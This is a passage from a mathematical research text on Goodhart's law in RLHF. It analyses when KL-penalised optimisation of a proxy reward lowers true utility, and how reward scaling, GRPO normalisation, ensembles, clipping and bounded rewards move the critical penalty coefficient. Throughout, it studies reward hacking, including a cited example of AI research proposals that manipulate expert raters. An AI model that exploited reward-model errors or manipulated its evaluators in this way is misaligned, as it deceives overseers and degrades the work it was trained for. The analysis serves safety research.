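El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the corresponding comparison for a goal and an error that both have power-law tails. Among the top candidates, the correlation between the measure and the goal approaches 1 if the error's tail is thinner than the goal's, and becomes negative if it is thicker. The exponential case is milder because there is still some gain in the goal when its tail is thinner than the error's.

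### Why independence protects utility

When V and X are independent, optimisation never lowers average utility. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this for selection above a threshold t. For any fixed error x, an output survives if V is above t − x, and discarding low values of V cannot lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds overall. The result also holds for tilting, because the derivative of E[V] with respect to θ is the variance of V, which is never negative.

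Without independence this protection disappears, even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. Suppose half the base policy's outputs are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The error is an exponential variable minus its mean, with rate 2 (mean 0.5) for good outputs and rate 1 (mean 1) for bad ones. The scores are right on average for both kinds, but large errors are more common among the bad outputs.

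The tilted policy gives the two groups total weights proportional to

good: exp(θ/2)·2/(2 − θ), and bad: exp(−2θ)/(1 − θ).

The bad outputs' rate sets the critical value of θ at 1. As θ approaches 1, the weight of the bad outputs grows without bound, while the weight of the good outputs stays finite.

| β | Average utility | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
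| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 1.01 | −0.62 | 81 |
| Limit as β falls to 1 | −1 | infinite |

As β decreases toward β_c, true utility peaks near β = 1.4 and falls below the base policy's average at about β = 1.05, and in the limit every output is bad. In general, if the error's tail rate depends on utility, the optimal policy near β_c concentrates on the kind of output with the smallest tail rate.

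*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that really good plans might sometimes be easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are. That alone would not help in this example, where good outputs are already easier to score. A proof checker helps because it also reliably rejects bad proofs, which removes the large errors that the optimal policy would otherwise find.

### Attempts to weaken the assumption

Drake Thomas, a co-author of the post and the later paper, wrote that he would not be surprised by a theorem that ruled out catastrophic outcomes under a milder condition than independence. The condition would be that the error is light-tailed at each level of utility and otherwise reasonably well behaved.

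Kwa and colleagues later reported that the obvious ways of weakening independence make the result false. In their counterexample, V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every V, but utility does not grow without limit as the reward threshold rises, because high rewards come far more often from error on outputs with V between −1 and 1 than from high utility.

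The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it is 1. Among outputs with V between −1 and 1, those with larger V need less error to exceed the threshold, and this advantage grows like exp(tv/4), so the selected utilities concentrate just below 1. The example still refutes the claim that utility gain is unlimited, but it does not refute the hope that Thomas expressed, since a utility of 1 is better than the base policy's average of 0.

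A small change to the good-and-bad example does refute it. Let the error be normal with variance 1 on good outputs and variance 4 on bad ones. An optimal policy exists for every β > 0, because both tails are lighter than exponential. With θ = 1/β, good outputs have weight exp(θ + θ²/2) and bad outputs have weight exp(−θ + 2θ²). Bad outputs outweigh good ones once β is below 0.75, and the average utility goes to −1 as β goes to zero.

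Larger losses are possible when utility has no lower limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an unbiased error for which average utility goes to minus infinity as the reward threshold rises. At each level of utility, the error takes one of two opposite values with equal probability. Its size grows so quickly as utility worsens that the highest rewards come mostly from terrible outputs whose error happened to be positive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can happen even if the error has the same variance at every level of utility. In their example, the error follows a power law whose exponent falls from 5 towards 4 as utility worsens, so very bad outputs have slightly thicker error tails.

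### How the coupling between utility and error matters

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two forms of dependence in detail. In the first, V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. They find that the average utility of outputs with reward above a high bar t grows like

t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This outcome has been called benign because utility grows without limit even though the correlation between reward and utility among the selected outputs goes to zero. Under a KL penalty, the result is simpler. Tilting shifts the average utility V by θ times its covariance with the proxy reward U, so E[V] = (a + c)/β.

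The conclusion that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when both tails are light requires a to be larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, then a + c is −0.5, and average utility falls without limit as β goes to zero.

In their summary of earlier results, they also call the outcome benign whenever utility and error are independent and both light-tailed. Exponential error is an exception because it keeps utility below a ceiling, which in their terms is the weak form of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's solution of the uniform case already shows this.

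In their second form of dependence, V is exponential with an average of 1, and given V = v the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v(x^(b−1) − 1)) for x ≥ 1,

where b is now a shape parameter. Averaging over V gives an overall tail of 1/x^(b−1), which is heavy. Among outputs whose error exceeds x, the average utility is 1/x^(b−1), so the largest errors come from the least useful outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selecting on reward drives average utility to zero at the same rate. A larger b means a lighter error tail and a faster fall, the opposite of what one would expect from the tail alone.

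At b = 2, the error at each level of utility has an exponential tail with rate v, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no β is large enough for an optimal policy to exist. The same problem arose with many prompts, but here it occurs within a single prompt, and the worst outputs have the lowest rates.

### Is independence ever a reasonable model?

The error X = U − V, the proxy reward minus the true utility, is not necessarily independent of V. If U and V were independent, for example, the covariance of X and V would be −Var(V). In the formula for jointly normal variables, a + c would then be zero, and optimising the proxy would leave average utility unchanged.

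The commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* who raised the problem of artificial smiling faces made the same objection to the post's own example, in which human experts rate an AI's research proposals. An expert's opinion is normally a good guide to quality, but it could be no guide at all for a proposal that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In terms of the table above, such proposals are bad outputs with a small tail rate, so the optimal policy would concentrate on them as β approached its critical value.

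Kwa and colleagues concede that the independence their theorems need "seems to be violated in practice". They cite *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true performance eventually declines as a policy optimises a small reward model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, and light-tailed independent error would not cause a decline. They therefore attribute the decline to dependence, suggesting that high-error outputs may have features that people dislike. They also acknowledge that the reward models in the earlier study might have had heavy-tailed error.

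Independent exponential error cannot explain the decline either, since it makes utility level off without ever falling. It would be consistent with a measured plateau, but a decline requires the error to depend on utility or have a heavier tail.

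## Why does rescaling the reward move the threshold?

The coefficient β is measured in units of reward per nat. A nat is a fixed unit, but the unit of reward depends on the reward model's training. If every reward doubles while β stays fixed, the penalty per nat halves relative to the rewards, so the critical value of β doubles.

### The scaling law

Multiply every reward by a positive constant c. The new reward cU exceeds x exactly when U exceeds x/c, so for an exponential tail

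P(cU > x) = P(U > x/c) = exp(−(λ/c)·x).

The tail rate becomes λ/c, and the critical value becomes c/λ, which is c·β_c. The objective gives the same answer:

E[cU] − β·KL = c·( E[U] − (β/c)·KL ).

Training on cU with coefficient β therefore has the same optimal policy as training on U with coefficient β/c. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 1.1, the optimal policy has an average reward of 11. Multiplying the rewards by 10 without changing β is equivalent to training on the original rewards with β = 0.11, where no optimal policy exists. Raising β to 11 as well restores the original optimal policy.

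Adding a constant b to every reward does not change the optimal policy or the threshold. It raises every policy's average reward by b and multiplies Z by exp(θb), which cancels when the weights are normalised. The constant can differ between prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. We can't tell whether a value such as β = 0.05 is above or below the threshold without knowing how widely the rewards spread.

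### Dividing by the standard deviation

The obvious remedy is to divide the reward by its standard deviation under the base policy. Setting c to one over the standard deviation gives

β_c after normalisation = 1/(λ × standard deviation).

| Reward | Standard deviation | β_c after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/λ | 1 |
| Laplace | √2/λ | 1/√2, or 0.71 |
| Gamma, shape k | √k/λ | 1/√k |
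| Gamma, k = 100 | 10/λ | 0.1 |
| Gaussian | any | no threshold |

As k grows, the gamma distribution becomes more Gaussian and its normalised threshold falls towards zero. Independent true utility also lowers the normalised threshold, because it adds variance without changing λ. For example, if the error is exponential with rate 1 and the utility is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the total variance is 2 and β_c is 0.71.

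Normalising a reward doesn't guarantee that β = 1 is safe, because the standard deviation describes the bulk of the outputs, while λ depends only on the far tail. Suppose again that one output in a million has an exponential reward, now with mean m, and the others have standard Gaussian rewards. The variance of the mixture is very nearly 1 + 2m²/1,000,000.

| Mean reward m of the rare group | Standard deviation of all rewards | β_c after normalisation |
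|---|---|---|
| No rare group | 1 | no threshold |
| 2 | 1.000004 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.0001 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 577 |

At m = 100, the rare group raises the standard deviation by 1% and moves the threshold from 0 to 99. As m grows further, the normalised threshold levels off, but only at about 707. In practice, normalisation would limit the threshold even less, because a developer estimates the standard deviation from samples. These usually miss the rare group, so the estimate is about 1 whatever m is.

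### What a unit of reward means

Most reward models learn from pairs of outputs, one of which a person preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts the log-odds that a person prefers the first output, then used the score as the reward. A difference of 1 predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a difference of 5 predicts 99.3%.

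At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by the odds that a person prefers the first. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the ratio by the twentieth power of those odds. If people prefer one summary to another 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, so at β = 0.05 the ratio grows by a factor of about 3,300.

The log-odds depend on the labellers as well as on the outputs. If people prefer an output 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.20. If a fifth of their answers are replaced by coin flips, the preference rate drops to 82% and the log-odds to 1.52. The same β then gives a stronger penalty relative to the reward, although the outputs are no better or worse. Noise of this kind is common. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers agreed on 72% of the comparisons in the training data.

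When preference labels have no noise, the scale of the learned reward depends on the reward model's accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and always marked the output with the higher gold score as preferred. Multiplying the learned scores by a larger constant then improves the fit on correctly ranked pairs and worsens it on wrongly ranked ones, so a more accurate model fits best at a larger scale. If all score differences had the same size, that size would be 0.85 at 70% accuracy and 2.20 at 90%. The more accurate model would have a critical coefficient 2.6 times as high merely because its scores are larger.

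Gao and colleagues corrected the reward scale after their experiments. They thought the original scale had probably not affected training, because their optimiser, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. That reasoning holds when β is zero, as it was in nearly all their runs. When β is positive, multiplying both the reward and the penalty by the same factor still has no effect under Adam, but multiplying only the reward by c changes the effective penalty coefficient to β/c.

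Comparisons also determine the scale only where people's choices vary. Log-odds of 10 and 20 correspond to preferences of 99.995% and 99.9999998%, which are too close to distinguish with any practical number of comparisons. The network's extrapolation therefore determines the far tail and λ.

Even the offset can be undetermined within a single prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a prompt with two kinds of answer, such as helpful replies and refusals, where labellers compare answers only within each kind. Adding M to the rewards of one kind and subtracting it from those of the other leaves the training loss unchanged. With M = 5 and β = 1, this shift changes the relative probability of the two kinds by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The shift does not move β_c, because it multiplies each kind's share of Z by a finite number, but it can badly distort the policy at any β.

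### Coefficients in use

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used the settings that are easiest to compare with the table above. They scaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, to keep its scale consistent while they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. They used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If the normalised reward were exponential, the threshold would be 10 and 33 times these values. If it were gamma-distributed, an optimal policy would exist at β = 0.03 only if the shape k were above about 1,100, where the distribution is practically Gaussian.

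Their variance pools all prompts, so it includes differences between prompts that no policy can exploit. If these differences made up half the variance, the typical standard deviation within a prompt would be 0.71 and an exponential reward would have β_c = 0.71, which would narrow the gap only slightly.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but did not rescale it. Their final models used β = 0.05. With rewards in log-odds and an exponential error tail, an optimum would exist at that β only if λ were above 20, meaning that errors became more than e times rarer with every additional 0.05 of log-odds.

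They also report the KL divergence of three runs with the same base policy and reward model, which ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats for β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. For a Gaussian reward, the optimal divergence grows like 1/β², so 3.8 nats would rise to 7.8 and then 15.2. For an exponential reward, 3.8 nats at β = 0.10 would put β_c at 0.085, and the other two runs, both below that threshold, would have no optimum. The measured growth is much closer to the Gaussian pattern, but this is weak evidence because there are only three runs and each may have stopped well short of its optimum.

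Later work at OpenAI used smaller coefficients. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02 for most runs, a value chosen ad hoc to keep the KL divergence in a range that seemed reasonable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, compared human ratings across coefficients and found the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2.

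Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all but one group of experiments. In that group, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping, and the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The earlier idealised model of training predicts something similar, because β affects only how far and how fast the policy tilts. The match was imperfect in the real runs, because the penalty raised the proxy score at the same divergence.

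Recent coefficients are no larger. In their 2026 experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.05 for PPO on a safety task, and their values for GRPO on summarisation included 0.00001 and 0.1. Within the range of KL divergence they examined, the weakest of these penalties, 0.00001, raised the reward by at most 0.175, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 at 0.1.

Taken at face value, all of these coefficients are far below 1. If reward errors had exponential tails about as wide as the overall spread of the reward, none of these training problems would have an optimum. The runs still produced usable models, but for the reasons given earlier, that is only weak evidence that an optimum existed.

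### Summing or averaging over tokens

Comparing β with 1/λ also requires checking how the code measures KL divergence. A language model writes an output token by token, and the log-ratio for the whole output is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The 2019 and 2020 papers both multiply the whole-output log-ratio by β. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which adds the reward model's score at the end of the output and spreads the penalty over the tokens. The token penalties still sum to the whole-output penalty, so β has the meaning used here.

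If the code instead counts the reward once per output and averages the KL term over L tokens, the coefficient on the whole-output divergence is β/L. For a 200-token output, a nominal β of 0.05 would give an effective coefficient of 0.00025, and the nominal critical value would rise from 1/λ to L/λ.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, averages over tokens but usually escapes this problem. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output an advantage, meaning its reward relative to the rest of the group. In the objective that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out, a single factor of 1/L multiplies both the advantage term and the KL term. The gradient for one output is, apart from clipping,

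(1/L)·( advantage × Σ ∇ln π(token) − β·Σ ∇KL(token) ),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and the sums run over the output's tokens. The factor 1/L gives short outputs more weight, but it leaves the ratio of reward to penalty alone. By contrast, *C-GRPO* (2026) multiplies the advantage by the log-probability summed over the tokens and applies β to a per-token KL estimate. If that estimate is an average, its β needs dividing by L.

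The comparison with 1/λ is only approximate for GRPO. GRPO's KL term penalizes each token for its own divergence from the base policy, but not for leading to contexts where later tokens diverge more.

### Normalising within each group

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this makes advantages comparable across prompts with different reward ranges. The group is sampled from the current policy, not the base policy, so the divisor changes during training, which has a large effect on the threshold.

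Dividing the reward by its standard deviation D under the current policy is equivalent to keeping the original reward and multiplying the coefficient β by D. When errors are exponential, stronger tilting widens the spread of rewards, so the penalty grows along with the errors.

In the idealised model of training, with very large groups, the tilt strength θ stops changing when θ = 1/(βD). For an exponential reward D = 1/(λ − θ), which gives

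θ = λ/(1 + β), and an average reward of (1 + β)/(βλ).

This solution exists for every positive β. In the original units, the coefficient ends at β·D = (1 + β)/λ, which is always a little above the critical value. So group normalisation with coefficient β leads to the same policy as a fixed unit-variance reward with coefficient 1 + β.

A policy at equilibrium can still have a large average error. With λ = 1, setting β to 0.1 or 0.01 leads to the policies found earlier for coefficients of 1.1 and 1.01, whose average errors are 11 and 101.

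*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that group normalisation makes the objective non-linear in the reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, GRPO implicitly maximises 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the share of correct answers. The same calculation for exponential rewards, whose standard deviation equals their average, gives the logarithm of the average reward. A logarithm grows so slowly that a KL penalty of any size eventually outweighs it.

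If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing by the standard deviation, the division scales both by the same factor, so it changes only the speed of training and the threshold returns to 1/λ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also argues for keeping the KL term outside the normalisation, but for a different reason: the advantage should rank outputs by reward alone.

Real groups are small, which limits the effect of extreme errors even more. In a group of K outputs, no reward can lie more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the group's average, which is 3.9 for K = 16. If the other rewards are ordinary, an error of a million therefore has almost the same effect as an error of a thousand. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that at K = 2, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. That paper leaves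 normalisation out of its experiments because it found that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the policy that training settles on.

The same division can also enlarge rewards. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes that for a correct-or-incorrect reward the divisor is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. If the model is right 1% of the time, the divisor is about 0.1, so normalisation makes the reward about ten times as large and a given β about ten times as weak relative to it.

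*C-GRPO* divides rewards by one standard deviation for the whole batch because its groups vary in size. Its rewards are bounded, but with exponential errors, a batch-wide divisor would limit the tilt strength on every prompt to what the worst prompt allows. In the earlier example, with λ = 2 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, the tilt strength could not exceed 0.5 on either, so the first prompt's average reward could rise only from 0.50 to 0.67, however small β was.

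### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also train n reward models and use their average score. Suppose each has an exponential error with rate λ, and the errors are independent of one another. Each model contributes its error divided by n, which has rate nλ, and the sum of n such errors has a gamma distribution with shape n and rate nλ. The critical value becomes

β_c = 1/(nλ).

With λ = 1, averaging five models lowers β_c from 1 to 0.2 but lowers the standard deviation of the error only to 0.45. If the developer then rescales the averaged error to unit variance, β_c rises to 0.45.

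The ceiling on utility also rises. For independent Gaussian utility with variance σ², it goes from σ²λ to nσ²λ above the base policy's average.

If all the models make the same error on the same output, averaging leaves β_c at 1/λ. In the realistic case, the errors are only partly shared. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with rate 2 and a private part with rate 0.5. Then β_c is 2 for one model, 1 for the average of two, and 0.5 for the average of four. Adding more models doesn't lower it further, because the shared part now sets the threshold. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons, or start from the same pretrained network, probably share their most extreme errors, since an output unlike the training data of one is unlike the training data of all.

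One bad model can also undo the benefit of averaging. If three models have λ = 2 and a fourth has λ = 0.25, the average of all four has β_c = 1, while the average of the three good ones has β_c = 0.17. Taking the lowest of the four scores instead of the average avoids this. If the errors are independent, the lowest error exceeds x only when all four do, so the rates add up to 6.25 and β_c is 0.16.

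Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when the reward is the average of n models, the true reward after optimal training approaches the value that a perfect reward model would give, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. Their theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the models' errors average to zero on every output, which rules out shared errors. The constant in front of 1/√n can also be enormous. For rewards between −B and B, it contains a factor of up to exp(2B/β), about 10⁴³ for B = 5 and β = 0.1. A second bound on this factor, one over the probability of the base policy's rarest output, is no more reassuring. The theorem supports ensembling in principle but doesn't show how many models are enough.

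### Logarithms and squares

Multiplying the reward by a constant moves the threshold, but bending the reward can remove it or make it infinite. Consider an exponential reward U, which is always positive, and train on ln U instead. Then

P(ln U > x) = P(U > exp(x)) = exp(−λ·exp(x)),

which falls faster than any exponential. The partition function, the base policy's average of U^θ, is finite for every θ, so an optimal policy exists at every positive β. Under this policy U has a gamma distribution with shape 1 + 1/β and rate λ, and its average is (1 + 1/β)/λ. This is exactly the average that group normalisation reaches with the same β. The reason is similar, as one method maximises the average of the logarithm and the other the logarithm of the average.

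Taking the logarithm of the reward lets a developer choose any β without losing the optimum. It does not raise utility above the earlier limit, because the policy still reweights outputs by reward alone.

Squaring has the opposite effect:

P(U² > x) = P(U > √x) = exp(−λ√x).

The tail of U² falls more slowly than every exponential, so Z is infinite at every positive θ and no β is large enough to make it finite. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed rewards therefore applies. With λ = 1, a policy that puts probability 0.001 on outputs with U above 100 raises the average of U² by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.09 nats. Putting probability 0.00001 on outputs with U above 1,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats.

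More generally, the reward U^p has a tail like exp(−λ·x^(1/p)). There is no threshold when 0 < p < 1 and β_c is infinite when p > 1, so β_c is finite and positive only at p = 1. Squaring a Gaussian reward with variance σ² gives it an exponential tail with β_c = 2σ², which is the same effect that produced a threshold in the control problem with a squared cost.

The choice between odds and log-odds matters for the same reason. If the log-odds have an exponential tail with rate λ, the odds exceed x with probability x^(−λ), which is a power law, so no β suffices. Conversely, no β suffices for a reward with the Pareto tail 1/x³, but its logarithm has an exponential tail with λ = 3, so β_c = 1/3.

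## What changes if the reward is bounded or the KL divergence is capped?

If the reward is bounded, an optimal policy exists at every positive β. When the error is close to exponential up to a high maximum M, the average reward rises steeply but continuously as β falls past 1/λ. Capping the KL divergence instead of penalizing it also removes the threshold. With exponential error, the best average reward grows smoothly with the cap, and at large caps each extra nat adds slightly more than 1/λ.

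### An exponential that stops at M

Suppose the base policy's error has a density proportional to exp(−λx) between 0 and M, and no output has an error above M. Tilting gives a density proportional to exp(−(λ − θ)x) on the same range. This has a finite total for every θ, even when θ is above λ and larger errors are more likely than smaller ones. The average reward is

1/(λ − θ) − M/(exp((λ − θ)M) − 1),

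or M/2 when θ = λ. The table uses λ = 1 and M = 20.

| β | Average reward, no maximum | Average reward, M = 20 | KL divergence, M = 20 (nats) | Objective, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.39 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.44 |
| 1 | no optimum | 10 | 7.0 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | no optimum | 13.4 | 10.6 | 3.87 |
| 0.67 | no optimum | 18.0 | 16.3 | 7.07 |

At β = 1 the tilted rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 20.

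The rise gets narrower as M grows. The average goes from 0.2M to 0.8M as θ goes from λ − 4.8/M to λ + 4.8/M. With λ = 1 and M = 20, this happens as β falls from 1.32 to 0.81. With M = 2,000, it happens as β falls from 1.002 to 0.998. With M = 2, the average rises gradually, from 0.84 at β = 2 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.16 at β = 0.67, with no visible transition.

Above β_c, the formulas for an unbounded exponential are accurate to within about 3% if M is at least five times the average reward they give. At β = 1.1 they give 11, so M would have to be at least 55. Below β_c, the unbounded problem has no optimum, but the bounded problem has one with an average reward of about M − 1/(θ − λ). In practice, the optimal policy then concentrates near the largest errors available.

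Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The same convention works for exponential tails. An exponential tail can extend to M only if the base policy gives outputs at that level a probability of about exp(−λM). Language models do assign probabilities that small, and the high-scoring sequence mentioned earlier had a log-probability of about −1,340. So λM could exceed 1,000 even with finitely many outputs, and the whole rise would then take place within half a percent of λ on either side.

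Mroueh calls bounded rewards an unrealistic assumption, because most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no upper limit. Theorists often assume them anyway. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) takes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and proves that the base policy's objective is within H³/(8β) of the optimum, where H is the effective number of steps. For a single step, a standard inequality for bounded variables bounds the gap by 1/(8β), which is 0.125 at β = 1. With exponential error and λ = 1, the gap at β = 1 is infinite.

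### Clipping

A developer can cap the reward by clipping, which replaces every reward above M with M. The policy can still produce outputs whose original reward exceeds M, but it gains nothing by preferring one of them to another. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the base policy restricted to outputs with reward of at least M.

Clipping the reward can work very well if utility and error are independent. With standard normal utility and exponential error with λ = 1, clipping the reward at 4 and lowering β towards zero gives an average utility of 0.999 at a KL divergence of 3.5 nats. Without clipping, the optimal policy needs about 95 nats to reach an average utility of 0.99, because most of the divergence comes from increasing the error.

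If utility and error are dependent, the result depends on where the limit is. In the earlier example with good outputs (V = 1) and bad outputs (V = −1), where large errors are more common among the bad ones, the averages as β goes to zero are:

| Clipping level | Share of base outputs at or above it | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05% | −0.76 |

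Without clipping, the best average utility at any β was about 0.45. A low clipping limit easily improves on that, but a limit of 5 makes the policy worse than the base policy once β is small enough. To choose a good limit, the developer has to know roughly the reward level above which errors outnumber good outputs.

Clipping is harmful when the extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. The exponential case has a milder version of this problem. When utility has tail rate 0.8 and the independent error has rate 1, average utility grows without limit as β falls to 1.25. If the developer clips the total reward at 20, average utility cannot exceed about 16.6, however small β is.

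If the reward has no upper limit, clipping the KL penalty instead of the reward leaves no optimal policy at any β. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses a common way of stabilising training, which limits each sampled log-ratio to between −τ and τ. The penalty then never exceeds βτ, so a policy that produces only outputs with reward above t has an objective of at least t − βτ, which grows without limit as t rises.

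Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming rewards between 0 and 1, but they note that clipping changes the objective in a way that more data cannot correct. Their rule for choosing τ clips a smaller fraction of outputs as the sample grows. The fraction is about 6% with 10,000 prompts, one output per prompt and 95% confidence. Near β_c, the outputs with the largest log-ratios also have the largest rewards, so clipping would weaken the penalty on the outputs where exponential error makes it necessary.

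### Sigmoid shaping

A sigmoid bounds the reward as clipping does, but without a sharp corner. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of a reference answer from each output's score and apply the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the output to the reference.

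Suppose the difference x from the reference is exponentially distributed with λ = 1. Raising x from 5 to 10 adds only 0.0066 to the shaped reward. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy therefore favours an output with x = 10 over one with x = 5 by an extra factor of 1.14, compared with exp(100) for the unshaped score. For large x the shaped reward is close to 1 − exp(−x), so as β falls, the average x under the optimal policy grows like ln(1/β), from about 3.4 at β = 0.05 to 7.5 at β = 0.001.

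Unlike the unshaped reward, a sigmoid reward is sensitive to added constants, because a constant moves the scores to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. The reference score therefore matters, and Fu and colleagues found that centred versions consistently won more comparisons than uncentred ones.

Their main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, another model compared the trained models' outputs with the starting model's. After one epoch, the model trained on the unshaped reward won 0.1% of the length-controlled comparisons, and the one trained on the sigmoid-shaped reward won 70.8%. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as did capping the reward at a fixed value.

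Another method in the comparison clipped each reward to within one standard deviation of a running mean, and it won 0%. An exponential reward has equal mean and standard deviation, so the upper limit is twice the current average reward and rises during training. That may explain part of the failure, though a method that rescaled rewards by their running minimum and maximum won 67%.

These results support limiting the reward, but they provide little evidence about its tail. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward and has trouble with very large values. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic.

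### Pass/fail rewards

A program that checks an answer and returns 1 or 0 gives the simplest bounded reward. If the base policy passes with probability A, the optimal policy passes with odds exp(1/β)·A/(1 − A). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses this relation to replace β with a target pass rate μ, which is easier to interpret:

β = 1 / ( ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(A/(1 − A)) ).

If the base policy has a pass rate A of 1%, a target pass rate of 90% corresponds to β = 0.147. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the base policy conditioned on passing, and its KL divergence from the base policy approaches −ln A, which is 4.6 nats here.

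A pass/fail checker can still be wrong, but only by one unit, so all wrong answers that pass get the same reward. If 5% of the base policy's outputs are correct and pass, and 1% are wrong and pass, then one sixth of the passing outputs are wrong. Lowering β does not increase that share, whereas with an exponential-tailed error it shifts probability towards ever larger errors.

Without a KL penalty, the model's answers can lose variety, because a policy that always gives one correct answer scores as well as one that gives all the correct answers in their original proportions. A small penalty makes the second policy score higher, but only if the model can represent it.

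*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difficulty with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Their KL divergences from the base policy are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective once β is below about 0.064. The paper argues that the same effect drives real models towards a few correct answers when they cannot represent the ideal policy exactly.

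### Training without a KL term

Dropping the penalty means setting β to zero, which is below β_c for any exponential reward. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, some 2025 work advocates this for training on verifiable rewards because it considers the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Boundedness is not part of that rationale, but it ensures that a maximum exists without the penalty. Without the penalty, a learned score with unbounded exponential error would have no optimum, and only the length and efficiency of training would limit the reward.

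Other methods with bounded rewards keep the KL penalty. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps the KL term to limit drift and stabilise training on restricted data. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 and a KL term.

A bounded reward guarantees that an optimum exists, but training may still fail to approach it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without the KL term collapsed on a task that gives a reward only at the end, with errors increasing during training. That term penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the latest samples, and the models were trained from scratch, so the result concerns stability, not distance from a base policy.

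*Target Policy Optimization* used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for a language model solving school mathematics problems. If that coefficient applied to the divergence of whole outputs, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000). A penalty this small has almost no effect on the best possible pass rate and can only influence which correct answers the policy gives and how training reaches the optimal policy.

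### A KL budget instead of a penalty

A developer can also set a budget d and look for the highest average reward among policies whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most d. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best policy is the tilted policy whose divergence equals the budget. For exponential error with λ = 1, its average reward m satisfies

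m − 1 − ln m = d.

This equation has a solution above 1 for every positive d. For other tail rates, λm replaces m.

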